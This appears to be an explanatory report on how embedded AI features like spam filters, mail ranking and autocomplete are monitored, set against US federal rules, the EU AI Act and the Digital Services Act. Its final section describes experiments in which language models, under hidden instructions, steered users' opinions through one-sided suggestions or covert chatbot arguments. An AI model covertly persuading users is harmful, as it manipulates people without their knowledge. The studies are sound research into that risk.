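# Monitoring small embedded AI features: autocomplete, ranking, spam filters and the gaps in their oversight

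## What small embedded AI features are and what it means to monitor them

Many AI models are embedded features, meaning that each does one narrow job inside a larger product that people open for some other purpose. For example, one completes sentences in an e-mail, and another orders the posts in a feed. An assistant, by contrast, is an AI product that people open to converse with it or give it tasks, as they do with ChatGPT.

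Organisations may monitor embedded features less closely than assistants, but no public study compares the two directly. The indirect evidence comes from the wording of laws, experiments on users, outside tests, error reports, and the experience of computer security with devices that keep few records.

### One mail service, four features

Imagine a mail service with a spam filter, a priority ranking, suggested text and a chat assistant.

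| Feature | What goes in | What comes out | Who sees the output | What record the provider could keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | An incoming message and the sender's history | A verdict: inbox or spam folder | The mail software, which files the message; the recipient only on opening the spam folder | The verdict, the reason for it and any later correction |
| Priority ranking | A message and the recipient's past dealings with its sender | A score | The recipient, who sees an order of messages but no score | The score, the data behind it and what the recipient did next |
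| Suggested text | The words typed so far, the subject and the message under reply | A few words that the writer can accept or ignore | The writer, and the addressee if the writer accepts | The suggestion and whether the writer took it |
| Chat assistant | A request, and any mail the assistant opens to answer it | An answer, a draft or an action | The person who asked | The conversation, the messages opened and the actions taken |

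The last column describes logs, which are stored records of what a system received, did or produced. The column before it describes surfaces, which are the points where a model's output reaches people or other software. One feature can have several surfaces. If a writer accepts a suggestion, for example, it also reaches the addressee, who cannot tell which words came from a model. The spam filter's surface is unusual because the filter's main effect on the recipient is that a message does not appear.

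Google has published the designs of two such features in Gmail, which show how much the records a feature could keep differ from those it does keep. *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox* (Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater, 2010) describes a ranking that draws on several hundred signals, such as the share of a sender's mail that the recipient reads. The model multiplies each signal by a weight and adds the results into a score *s*, using one set of weights shared by all users and an additional set for the individual user. The formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)) then turns the score into the probability that the recipient will act on the message within a set time, for example by opening it or replying. To train the model, the service keeps a temporary log of the signals and what the recipient then did, and it deletes the signals after training.

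*Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that suggests text based on the words typed so far, the subject, the previous e-mail, the date and time, and the user's locale. It runs on almost every keystroke, and nine in ten requests have to finish within 60 milliseconds. The writer sees only the top suggestion, and only when the model's confidence passes a threshold. Many runs therefore show the writer nothing, and a provider has to decide whether to record those too.

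Business customers of Gmail get some logs. According to Google's *Better information on spam messages in Email Log Search* (2018), administrators can look up why the filter flagged a message. Google's *Schema for Gmail logs in BigQuery* lists separate events for when a user marks mail as spam or not spam and when Gmail reclassifies mail after delivery. For Gemini, the family of AI models behind Google's assistant, Google's *Gemini for Workspace log events* lists the user, the application, the action, the time and the place in the interface where the interaction began. Google describes this list as incomplete, and it doesn't include the text of prompts or answers. These customer logs therefore give reasons for the spam filter's decisions, but for the assistant they mostly show that someone used it. What Google records for its own staff is not public.

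### Monitoring as five stages

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) defines monitoring as any type of measurement after release, which includes even an occasional field study. Whether anyone would notice a fault depends on a narrower kind of monitoring, which is collecting records of a running system and examining them for faults or misuse. This work has five stages.

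1. Somebody knows that the feature exists. In practice it appears in an inventory, a maintained list of the systems an organisation runs, with an owner for each.
2. The feature's activity goes into a log.
3. The organisation keeps the log until someone needs it.
4. A rule, a statistical test or a complaint flags something unusual.
5. A person examines what the flag points to.

Security teams already work along these lines. Control 8 of the safeguards published by the Center for Internet Security (CIS) begins with the instruction to "collect, alert, review, and retain audit logs". Its step for collecting logs depends on an inventory of the organisation's equipment. CIS calls for keeping logs for at least 90 days and reviewing them every week. It also warns that many organisations keep logs to satisfy compliance rules but rarely analyse them, so intruders sometimes control machines for months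 or years. CIS wrote these rules with intruders in mind, and the numbers may not suit an AI feature. A spam filter that blocks a supplier's invoices does its damage within days, while a slow skew in a ranking could take more than 90 days to show.

A blind spot is a surface where nobody would notice a fault or misuse because one of the stages is missing. The stages run in series, so a gap in one wastes the effort put into the others.

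Suppose an update to the imagined mail service makes the ranking place appointment letters from one hospital lower. If the ranking is not on any inventory, no one has the job of checking it after the update. If the service stores the final order of messages but not the scores, an engineer can see that the letters moved down but has little to explain why. If it deletes the signals after training, as Priority Inbox did, the evidence will be gone by the time a patient complains a month later. An alarm tied to overall accuracy would not go off, because one hospital's letters are too few to move the average. An alarm that does go off may reach a team with no instructions for responding. One participant in the workshops behind the report by Rao and colleagues said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

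### Three meanings of "peripheral"

People who call a feature peripheral may mean that its model is small, that it is a minor part of the product, or that the organisation gives it little attention. Only the lack of attention is a failure of oversight. A small model or a minor role in the product is at most an unreliable sign of such a failure.

Priority Inbox used a weighted sum, about the simplest kind of model there is, but Aberdeen and colleagues called it "one of the largest and most user facing applications of ML at Google". For Smart Compose, Chen and colleagues tested models with between about 78 million and 507 million parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and chose a simpler design than the best performers because it was faster. Gmail had more than 1.5 billion users at the time. A ranking or suggestion model in a product of that size can reach a billion people,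 even though it is called a convenience and isn't why they use the product.

The reverse also happens. Gemini, a model family that also powers a prominent chat product, summarises e-mail threads in a few lines above the messages. The feature is a minor part of the product, but there is no reason to assume that the model is small. The spam filter also has a modest place in the product, but it is plainly not neglected, since Google logs reasons and corrections for it.

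The number of people a feature reaches and how badly an error affects them seem to be better guides to what an organisation should monitor than the size of the model or the prominence of the feature. Choosing by size would leave out Priority Inbox, and choosing by prominence would leave out the thread summaries.

### How a feature can arrive without a review

In a notice dated 10 November, Google (2026) extended two Gemini features to all adult users of Workspace, its office suite for businesses and schools. One puts a summary at the top of long e-mail threads. The other, "Help me write", drafts a message from a short prompt or revises an existing one. Both are on by default for users who have Gmail's "smart features" enabled, and Google allowed up to 15 days for the rollout. Users can turn them off, and administrators can disable Gemini in Gmail. Personal accounts and some Workspace editions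 already had both tools, according to *Google brings Gemini email summaries and writing tools to more Gmail users* (Sood, 2026), but the tools were new to organisations that had approved Gmail before it contained them.

Organisations tend to examine software when they buy it or launch it, and the November change involved neither. The supplier and the product stayed the same, so a customer's inventory kept by product name would have listed "Gmail" both before and after the change.

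Refusing the features is also harder than it appears from the notice. *Gmail Turned On AI for Your Whole Team. Decide Where It Stays* (Alamo, 2026) explains that administrators can set a default for smart features, which users can override. Turning smart features off removes the summaries, but the Gmail part of that setting also controls the inbox tabs, Smart Compose and Smart Reply. Only two enterprise plans and a few education plans include a narrower switch for Gemini in Gmail. On other plans, a firm that doesn't want AI summaries of its payroll mail has to give up the older features too, or ask its staff to change their own settings.

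These features do get some monitoring. Google announced the change publicly, and a year earlier it had built some of the tools for recording their use. According to Google's *Access Gemini Audit logs using the Reporting API* (2025), administrators can see which application and feature a person used, such as "help me write". Google's *Updates to Gmail log events* (2025) added an event for Gemini's access to message content, after customers asked for more detail. Gaps are more likely on the customer's side, since the customer has to know that the feature has arrived and appoint somebody to read the log.

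How often customers fail to do so is unknown. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI in companies, describes departments independently adopting AI features in purchased software until the company may no longer know what systems it has. *AI Trust OS* (2026) describes a similar problem in software that companies build themselves, where engineers' experiments become production features without being formally registered. Both papers propose a solution to the problem they describe, but neither measures how common it is.

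### Other reasons for thin oversight

Missing reviews are one of several explanations. The report by Rao and colleagues is the best available collection of the others, and it draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 with more than 250 participants. The workshop material consists of anonymous remarks, mostly about generative AI. These remarks are good evidence of what practitioners worry about but weak evidence of how common each problem is.

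Ownership was one of participants' worries. They asked who should do the monitoring, who is responsible for resolving incidents and, if anyone finds something, "who can act on it?" An embedded feature makes these questions harder because the supplier runs the model while the customer knows which messages matter, so each can reasonably assume that the other is monitoring it.

The volume of runs also makes monitoring harder. If a model runs on almost every keystroke, a 500-character email can trigger several hundred runs, whereas a user of the chat assistant might have sent a single request. Full records of those runs would be expensive to store and even more expensive to examine. Some participants described the cost of comprehensive monitoring as significant, and one said that customers have little incentive to pay extra for it.

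Privacy rules also make these features harder to monitor. The Smart Compose team developed its system without being able to look at the underlying e-mails, and members of the Priority Inbox team examined only data from their own accounts when debugging their models. Such rules protect correspondents who never agreed to have an engineer read their mail, but they also keep engineers from seeing strange results that they might have recognised as faults.

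The stakes also seem low. Rao and colleagues list as an open question when AI features inside commercial products become "a marginal enough change to not require monitoring". Some laws already exempt certain narrow uses, which partly answers the question. Workshop participants did not settle it, and one wondered when it is even useful to separate the AI from the product around it.

### The case that narrow features need less watching

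Narrow features are older than chat assistants, so their makers have had longer to learn how they fail. The designers of Priority Inbox, for example, drew ideas from Gmail's existing spam detection. Rao and colleagues note that automated monitoring of traditional machine learning came before the current generation of AI, and that its tools cover only a small part of what more advanced systems require. If so, those tools suit a ranking model better than a chat assistant.

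Narrow features are also easier to measure, because what users do next shows whether a prediction was right. Aberdeen and colleagues compared their model's predictions with what recipients then did and found an accuracy of about 80%, plus or minus five percentage points. On 160,000 messages that users had marked by hand, the shared model alone had an error rate of 45%, which fell to 31% with personal weights and thresholds. Chen and colleagues could score Smart Compose by exact match, the percentage of suggested phrases identical to what the user actually wrote. An assistant's free-form answer can rarely be checked against a correct answer in this way, and the workshop participants named the lack of reliable reference data as an obstacle.

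A narrow feature can also do less. The ranking in the imagined mail service cannot send a message, and suggested text enters a message only if the writer accepts it. Designers can restrict a feature further. Smart Compose, for example, can drop offensive words before it forms a suggestion.

All of this applies to faults that somebody has thought to measure. Chen and colleagues found gender bias in their models by testing the suggestions as well as scoring them. A sentence about meeting an investor produced the suggestion "Did you want to meet him", and the same sentence about a nurse produced "her". Exact match would not have singled out the problem, since "him" counts as correct whenever the original writer wrote "him". The team removed every suggestion that contained a gendered pronoun.

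The argument that these features do limited harm has a similar gap. A badly ranked message may cause nothing worse than a late reply. But the same model ranks mail for millions of people, and those harmed by an error see no sign of it because their inbox still appears in a plausible order.

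## What laws and official inventories leave out

If the people harmed by an error cannot see it, someone else has to look for it. Laws and official guidance partly determine who does by specifying which AI systems an organisation must list, which must keep logs and which need an assessment. The US rules discussed here come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management. They bind agencies as buyers and users of AI, while the European Union's rules also bind the companies that make it.

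### An exemption for word processors and maps

On 3 April 2025, OMB issued two memos on AI, one about buying it and one about using it. The first, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22), requires an agency acquiring an AI system to bring together officials from different fields, work out early whether the system is likely to serve a high-stakes purpose, and include a contract term that bans training commercial models on the agency's non-public data without its consent.

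The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 excludes any "common commercial product" with embedded AI, "such as a word processor or map navigation system", from its definition of an AI system, so these duties do not cover such products. OMB adopted the exclusion and told agencies to consider whether a product is on general sale, rather than specialised or customised for an agency, and whether it has substantial purposes besides AI. In OMB's example, common word-processing software that suggests text or corrects spelling would probably be exempt, but word-processing software used mainly for its AI would probably not be.

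The memo would very likely not cover the imagined mail service's spam filter, priority ranking and suggested text, because anyone can buy the service and its main purpose is to carry mail. The memo would cover a chat assistant bought as a separate product. The same assistant bundled with the mail service is a harder case, because the second test applies to the product as a whole, and a mail service still has a purpose besides AI however capable its assistant becomes. The exemption therefore depends partly on whether the AI is sold separately or as part of a larger product.

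M-25-22 applies to new contracts and renewals, so an agency has an occasion to ask again about a product's AI features when it renews a contract, but not when the supplier adds a feature mid-contract.

Federal policies on privacy and computer security still apply to exempt products, such as a word processor. The agency can skip only the extra steps that M-25-22 adds for AI.

### What agencies had to list in 2025

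The government's public lists of its AI do cover the products that M-25-22 leaves out. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) instructs agencies to report all their uses of AI, whether the AI stands alone or is part of another system, and whether the agency built or bought it. An agency that is unsure whether to report a use should include it.

The guidance excludes national security systems and the intelligence agencies. It also excludes basic and applied research, unless the research aims at a particular application for the agency, already influences decisions about individuals, or is subject to an agreement to move it into operation. The Defense Department does not have to submit an inventory.

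The second of the April memos, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, also rules out treating a system as too simple to count as AI because it has few parameters or little training data. A learned weighted sum like the one in Priority Inbox would count, but a filter that follows only rules written by people would not.

OMB judged it impractical to require a separate report on every piece of AI in off-the-shelf software, so it listed 20 common uses that agencies can report collectively on a much shorter form. They include sorting incoming e-mail, using AI tools in word processors, summarising long reports and planning routes with map applications. The list therefore covers both word processors and maps, the two examples Congress gave of products outside its definition. It doesn't name spam filters, but an agency could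 report them under e-mail sorting or under security controls for its computers, another of the 20 uses.

The US International Trade Commission (USITC), a small agency that investigates trade disputes, published one of these lists in January 2026. USITC's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) has eleven rows, each giving a use, a product and an estimated number of licences or users, which is "1-100" in every case. Nine rows name Microsoft's M365 Copilot, including those for sorting e-mail and for AI tools in word processors. No row covers a spam filter or any other security tool. The commission may have no such tool that uses AI, or its staff may not have thought of the mail filter as AI.

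OMB has up to 23 fields for each use that an agency reports individually, covering such things as the problem the AI should solve, its outputs, the data behind it and whether it involves personal information. It has nine more for deployed uses in the most serious category, the only uses for which it asks whether the agency has a process for ongoing monitoring. A row like the USITC's therefore helps only with the first stage of monitoring, knowing that the feature exists, and even for that stage it doesn't identify an owner. It also has no information about logs, retention or alarms.

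This thin treatment extends beyond embedded features, however. The 20 uses also include drafting documents and generating code, which people commonly ask assistants to do, and the USITC listed both under the same Copilot licence as its e-mail sorting. The shorter form applies to common, commercially available uses in any kind of product. The collective lists are therefore weak evidence that agencies watch small features less closely than assistants.

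### Which uses need an assessment

OMB classes a use of AI as high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on such things as a person's rights, access to credit or housing, or health and safety. M-25-21 requires agencies to test such a system before release, write an impact assessment, monitor the system in use, train its operators and offer people a way to appeal where appropriate. The monitoring must be able to detect changes to the system after release and changes in how people use it. An agency that cannot comply and has no waiver must stop using the AI.

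OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it is used for certain purposes, including pre-employment screening, detecting fraud against government services, and blocking or limiting the reach of protected speech. An agency can rebut the presumption in writing. OMB does not discuss filters that hide a citizen's complaint in an agency's spam folder. Read literally, such a filter comes close to limiting the reach of speech, but it would also have to be a principal basis for an agency's decision or action.

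The OMB memo's account of risk recognises the kind of harm a filter can do. It includes cases in which nobody can readily see that a decision took place, such as when an AI application "silently declines to take an action". But the monitoring duty depends on the high-impact label, which an embedded feature gets only if the agency sees that people are basing decisions on its output. A spam filter or a ranking influences what an official reads before any decision begins, so its influence is easy to miss and hard to call a principal basis for a decision.

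Record-keeping rules could in principle fill the gap, since the Federal Records Act obliges agencies to preserve certain records whether or not AI was involved. In August 2026 the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) set out how the law applies to AI inputs, outputs and audit trails. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports that using AI for "personal convenience" does not have to follow the retention rules. That phrase could easily describe a suggested sentence that an official accepts or ignores. If so, there might be no records in which to find a pattern across thousands of such suggestions.

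### How complete the inventories are

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined the inventories several times. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covered the inventories for fiscal year 2022, in which 20 agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI. Five agencies gave comprehensive information about each use. The other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate entries. Some entries lacked required details, such as the stage a project had reached. Two inventories included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI.

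The five-in-20 figure describes the quality of entries and does not estimate how many systems were missing from the list. An auditor can see that an entry lacks a date, but finding an unlisted system takes a different kind of search. The figure also predates the collective form.

Official inventories can miss an entire AI system, as happened at the Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to and advises small firms. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, published in May 2026, describes a machine-learning model that the SBA adopted in 2021 to prevent fraud in its pandemic loan programmes. The agency published no inventory for 2021 to 2023 because officials believed they had no AI to report. They had not asked about AI outside the office of the chief information officer.

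The SBA introduced a central reporting form in 2024 and compiled an internal list of 21 uses, but never published the list. Officials could not tell GAO why. The agency had not documented its decisions, and the staff responsible for the inventory had left. The SBA published its first inventory in March 2026, about six weeks after the deadline, with seven uses in early development.

Six months later the SBA's inspector general found that the inventory also omitted a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans, as Bracken (2026) reports in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*. SBA managers maintained that the pilot was not high-impact, although its model could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and OMB's list of presumed high-impact purposes supports that view, since it includes both access to loans and the detection of fraud against government services. The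 SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including a process for collecting every AI use across the agency and a better one for identifying high-impact uses.

The SBA case is good evidence that inventories fail when nobody is responsible for them, but it is weak evidence about which kind of AI they miss most. Neither fraud model is a small feature of an office product, and an agency that loses track of a model that judges loans may still keep track of the ranking in its mail. OMB's checklist includes mail and word processors as places to look for AI, and one office usually buys those for the whole agency. The checklist has no line for a model commissioned by a single programme.

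Official inventories show some signs of improvement. In 2024 GAO found gaps in the Department of Homeland Security's inventory for 2023. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that by February 2026 GAO had found the required information in the department's newest inventory, though the entries contained little about how well immigration enforcement tools performed. FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* puts the 2025 total across agencies at about 3,600 uses, some 70% more than a year earlier. Part of that rise could reflect better reporting, because the total counts what agencies disclosed.

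### The tiers of the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act sorts AI systems by what they are for. It bans a few practices, places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, requires certain disclosures from some others, and imposes almost no duties on the rest. The European Commission calls this last group minimal or no risk and gives spam filters as an example. Spam filters are still AI systems under the Act, whose definition covers any machine-based system that infers predictions, recommendations or decisions from its input.

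The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act's text with the July 2026 changes marked. A system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product that needs an independent safety check, such as a machine or a medical device, or a safety component of one. Or it can serve a purpose listed in an annex to the Act, such as screening job applicants. The 2026 amendment narrowed the first route. Systems that serve only convenience, user assistance or efficiency no longer count as safety components unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

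The second route has an exemption for systems that pose no significant risk. It can apply where a system performs "a narrow procedural task", improves work a person has already finished, looks for deviations from past decisions, or prepares for a later assessment. It never applies to a system that profiles individuals. The provider itself judges whether its system is exempt, and must document that judgement before selling the system and show the documents to the authorities if they ask.

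The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot when a system presents a risk or has changed substantially. Providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, about twice the 90 days that CIS recommends for security logs. If a mail ranking were high-risk, its logs would still be available when a patient complained after a month that it had placed a hospital's letters too low to be noticed. An ordinary mail ranking is not high-risk, so the Act does not require logs for it.

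The Act does not yet require logging for most high-risk systems either. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the July 2026 amendment, postponed many high-risk duties, including logging, from August 2026 to December 2027.

The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, which it defines as the use the provider specifies in its instructions and sales material. Suppose a firm's recruiters receive applications by e-mail, and the mail service's priority ranking places some applicants far down the inbox. Software sold for filtering applications would be on the high-risk list. The ranking can have a similar effect on an applicant, but its provider sold it for sorting mail. The Act could treat the firm as the provider of a high-risk system if the firm deliberately turned the ranking into a screening tool, but in this case nobody has decided to do that.

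The Act comes closest to separating assistants from embedded features in its disclosure tier. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and this rule fits a chat assistant far better than a ranking. Providers of systems that generate text must also mark it as artificial in machine-readable form, unless the system only assists with standard editing. That exception clearly covers a spelling corrector, but probably not a tool that writes a whole e-mail from a short prompt.

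The table shows how the American and European rules would probably treat the imagined mail service.

| Feature | US purchasing memo (M-25-22) | US federal inventory for 2025 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Exempt as part of a common product | Collective entry, if the agency regards it as AI | No specific duties |
| Priority ranking | Exempt as part of a common product | Collective entry | No specific duties unless sold for a listed purpose |
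| Suggested text | Exempt, and close to OMB's own example | Collective entry | Marking of generated text, except for standard editing |
| Chat assistant | Covered if bought separately, doubtful if bundled | Collective entry for common tasks, individual entry for others | Disclosure that it is AI, and marking of generated text |

These rules don't require any of the four to keep a log as long as it serves ordinary correspondence. The assistant gets somewhat more attention when an agency buys it and when a person first uses it, but the difference largely disappears once it is running.

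### Rankings on very large platforms

Another European law, the Digital Services Act of 2022, places its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Their providers must assess the risks their services create for society, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to fundamental rights, and take steps to reduce them. They must repeat the assessment every year and before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Independent auditors check their compliance annually.

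The law explicitly requires providers to examine their recommender systems, the software that selects and orders what users see. The largest services must also offer a version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling the user. The ordering of a social feed is an embedded feature, and the law requires yearly assessments and audits of it because so many people see the result.

It is less clear whether the Digital Services Act's rules on recommender systems cover search suggestions. The Act defines a recommender system as an automated system that an online platform uses to suggest specific information to users or to set its order and prominence, and the definition expressly covers search results. A suggested query is arguably "specific information" too, but it appears before the user has searched, and the definition applies to online platforms, which the Act treats separately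 from search engines. The question matters less for the largest search engines, because their risk assessments have to cover recommender systems "and any other relevant algorithmic system", which is broad enough to include search suggestions. Smaller search engines don't have to do these assessments.

The law's duties for online platforms don't cover e-mail, because a platform is defined as a service that spreads information to the public, and e-mail goes to recipients chosen by the sender. A system that ranks mail for a billion users is therefore exempt from duties that apply to a public feed with 50 million. This is defensible because examining how a service ranks private messages is more intrusive than examining how it ranks public posts, but it doesn't reduce the risk of a message being badly placed.

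### Whether effort follows risk

The case for exempting small features is that oversight takes time, which should go where errors do the most harm. OMB says the effort should be proportionate to the intended use. In the audit, 15 of 20 agencies could not fill in their forms properly for about 1,200 uses, many still at the planning stage. Requiring 23 fields for every spelling corrector would have produced many more poor entries and left less time for the fraud models.

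A weakness of both OMB's rules and the AI Act is that they measure risk by what a single use decides, so a feature that decides little each time passes however often it runs. If a ranking feature with ten million users wrongly delays one message a day for one user in a thousand, it delays 10,000 messages a day. Nearly all of these delays are trivial, and it is doubtful that many trivial delays add up to something a law should treat as grave. But if one delayed message in a thousand is a court date or a test result, ten people a day suffer a serious harm. An office tool with 500 users and the same error rate would cause one such harm about every five years, yet both rankings would fall into the same category.

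OMB's individual form has no field for the number of people affected. The collective lists give a licence count, which covers users inside the agency but not the citizens who write to it. Under the AI Act, when the Commission considers adding a purpose to the high-risk list, it must weigh how widely people use such systems, how many of them a harm could affect and whether they can opt out. A provider classifying its own product does not have to weigh these factors.

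Changes after release are a second gap. M-25-21 calls for reassessment when an update meaningfully alters a system's impact, and the AI Act has a similar concept of "substantial modification", but both apply only to systems already classed as high-impact or high-risk. Other systems in the federal inventories are regularly checked once a year, so a feature added in February can go unlisted until the following winter. Even then the inventory may not show the change, because an agency that had already reported Gemini for improving written communication would submit the same entry after Google added a tool that drafts whole messages.

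This objection is a better argument for sorting features differently than for fully assessing all of them. The Digital Services Act shows that a legislature can use reach as a threshold and require a new assessment before an important launch. Its method would be excessive for most office software, and yearly assessments by the provider may still miss faults that only outside tests of the rankings would find. A less burdensome remedy would be to add three facts to each collective entry: who owns the feature, roughly how many people its output affects inside and outside the organisation, and when the supplier last changed it. An agency could then use recorded facts to justify exempting a spelling corrector, and would have a reason to review the exemption when any of them changed.

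## Experiments on how autocomplete influences its users

OMB gives word-processing software that suggests text as an example of AI that needs no extra steps at purchase. This exemption makes sense if a bad suggestion only wastes a moment of the writer's time. Several experiments have tested whether suggestions can also influence people's opinions, by giving them suggested text that favours one side of a public question and then asking for their views.

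### Biased suggestions on five public questions

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) report two experiments whose hypotheses and analysis methods they had preregistered. The 2,582 participants wrote short essays in an editor that resembled an ordinary word processor. As some of them typed, a language model suggested the next phrase, which they could insert by pressing tab. The researchers had instructed the model to take one side.

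In the first experiment described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 participants wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote without help. Another received suggestions of about 24 words each from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, all in favour of the tests. A third group read a list of the model's arguments before writing without autocomplete, so the researchers could check whether the information alone would change minds. Everyone then took a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to hide the purpose of the study.

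On a five-point scale, the autocomplete group ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position than the group without help. Autocomplete also had a stronger effect than the list, so information alone doesn't fully explain the shift. Repetition and timing may account for some of the difference, because people read the list once, before they began, whereas the suggestions kept appearing while they wrote.

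In the second experiment, researchers asked 1,097 participants for their opinions weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions came from the more advanced GPT-4 and leaned conservative or liberal depending on the topic. People who saw the suggestions moved from their earlier positions toward the view the suggestions favored, while the control group did not move. This result is stronger than the first experiment's because it compares people with their own earlier answers and covers four topics.

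In the first experiment, about 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted none of the suggested words, and their opinions shifted too. This suggests that reading a suggestion can be enough to shift someone's opinion. The size of the shift in this group is less certain than the main result, because people chose whether to accept suggestions and so the group was not random.

Few participants seem to have noticed the bias. About three-quarters of those with AI support described the suggestions as "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The remaining quarter did not all necessarily notice the bias, since some may have had no view. Most participants also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

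### Why the warnings may have failed

In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants before the writing task that the suggestions would be biased, and told others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team had expected the advance warning to work, because similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation.

The experiments did not establish why the shift happens, so explanations of why the warnings failed are also tentative. Williams-Ceci mentions three possible mechanisms: people may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, they may infer their opinions from it, or the suggested arguments may come to mind more easily afterwards. A general warning would do little to prevent any of these, because the person would still have read the arguments and written the essay. The team wonders whether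 a warning has to appear beside the suggestion to work.

Another explanation, from Requarth (2026) in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, is that recognising a wrong suggestion is a different skill from noticing that one's overall sense of a problem has changed. A warning might make writers check each suggestion more carefully without helping them notice the overall change.

### How a suggestion enters the writing

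Interviews with people who had just used such a tool support part of Requarth's account. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, asked 19 people to write about social media's effect on society with an assistant that either praised or criticised social media throughout. The participants then watched a replay of their session and explained what they had been thinking.

Participants described three steps. First, a suggestion appeared when they paused to think, and they read it instead of finishing their own thought. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one said. Next, they decided whether to keep it, mainly by asking themselves whether they agreed. Suggestions passed this test easily. One participant who had planned to stress the benefits of social media accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Finally, participants reworded the text or added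 an example from their own lives, but usually kept the underlying idea. Some who rejected a suggestion wrote a rebuttal to it, so it still affected what they wrote about.

Participants felt in control throughout because they could delete or change anything. But they couldn't control which ideas the model offered them.

The same paper also analyzes 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment with a similar design, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), which recorded every keystroke. People with AI help took about 31% of their text from the suggestions but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people without it. They had suggestions on screen for nearly two minutes of a four-minute task, which suggests that reading them took up much of the time they might have saved.

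Bhat and colleagues used a language model to sort the text into 20 topics. If a writer saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the essay would cover it were 3.97 times as high, which would raise a 20% chance to about 50%. In the words that people typed themselves, the odds of covering the topic were 1.65 times as high, which would raise a 20% chance to about 29%. This may help explain why people who accept no suggestions can still change their minds, since they can pick up an idea from a suggestion without accepting it.

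Some of this association probably runs in the other direction, because autocomplete continues what the writer has begun. Someone who mentions bullying is more likely to see a suggestion about bullying. The differences between the groups are better evidence of influence, because the original experiment assigned people to groups at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, and those with the positive assistant wrote more about global connections.

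### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

A much longer experiment found a much smaller effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot with web search, voice input and other features of commercial assistants, and paid registered voters in three US states to use it. After a month of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

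For 1,422 participants, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the person's existing view on universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. It was to do so only when the conversation offered a natural opening, at most once per conversation and in a sentence or two. Another 1,106 people used the chatbot without the instruction. The remaining 632 also used it without the instruction for eight weeks, then had one conversation in the final survey with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

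Covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers also counted support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a yes vote in an imaginary referendum. The covert arguments raised the yes vote by about 1 percentage point, and the open conversation raised it by 21. The margin of error for the covert arguments runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so their true effect on votes could be zero.

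Part of the reason is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of basic income, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics for everyone. Even then, 40% of the covert group never saw basic income mentioned. But Velez and colleagues estimated that the effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations among people who did receive the covert argument. The covert passages about basic income had a median length of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

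### Whether the results conflict

| Experiment | Who chose the subject | What the AI did | When researchers measured opinion | Shift toward the AI's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete (Williams-Ceci and colleagues) | The researchers | Suggested one-sided phrases as people wrote | Just after the essay | Almost 0.5 points on a five-point scale |
| Covert chatbot (Velez and colleagues) | The user | Added a sentence or two when an opening arose | At the end of eight weeks | 0.05 points on a five-point scale |
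| Open chatbot (Velez and colleagues) | The researchers | Argued openly | Just after the conversation | 0.49 points on a five-point scale |

The survey questions differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Even so, the two large effects come from experiments in which the researchers set the subject and asked for opinions right afterwards, while the small effect comes from people talking about whatever they liked.

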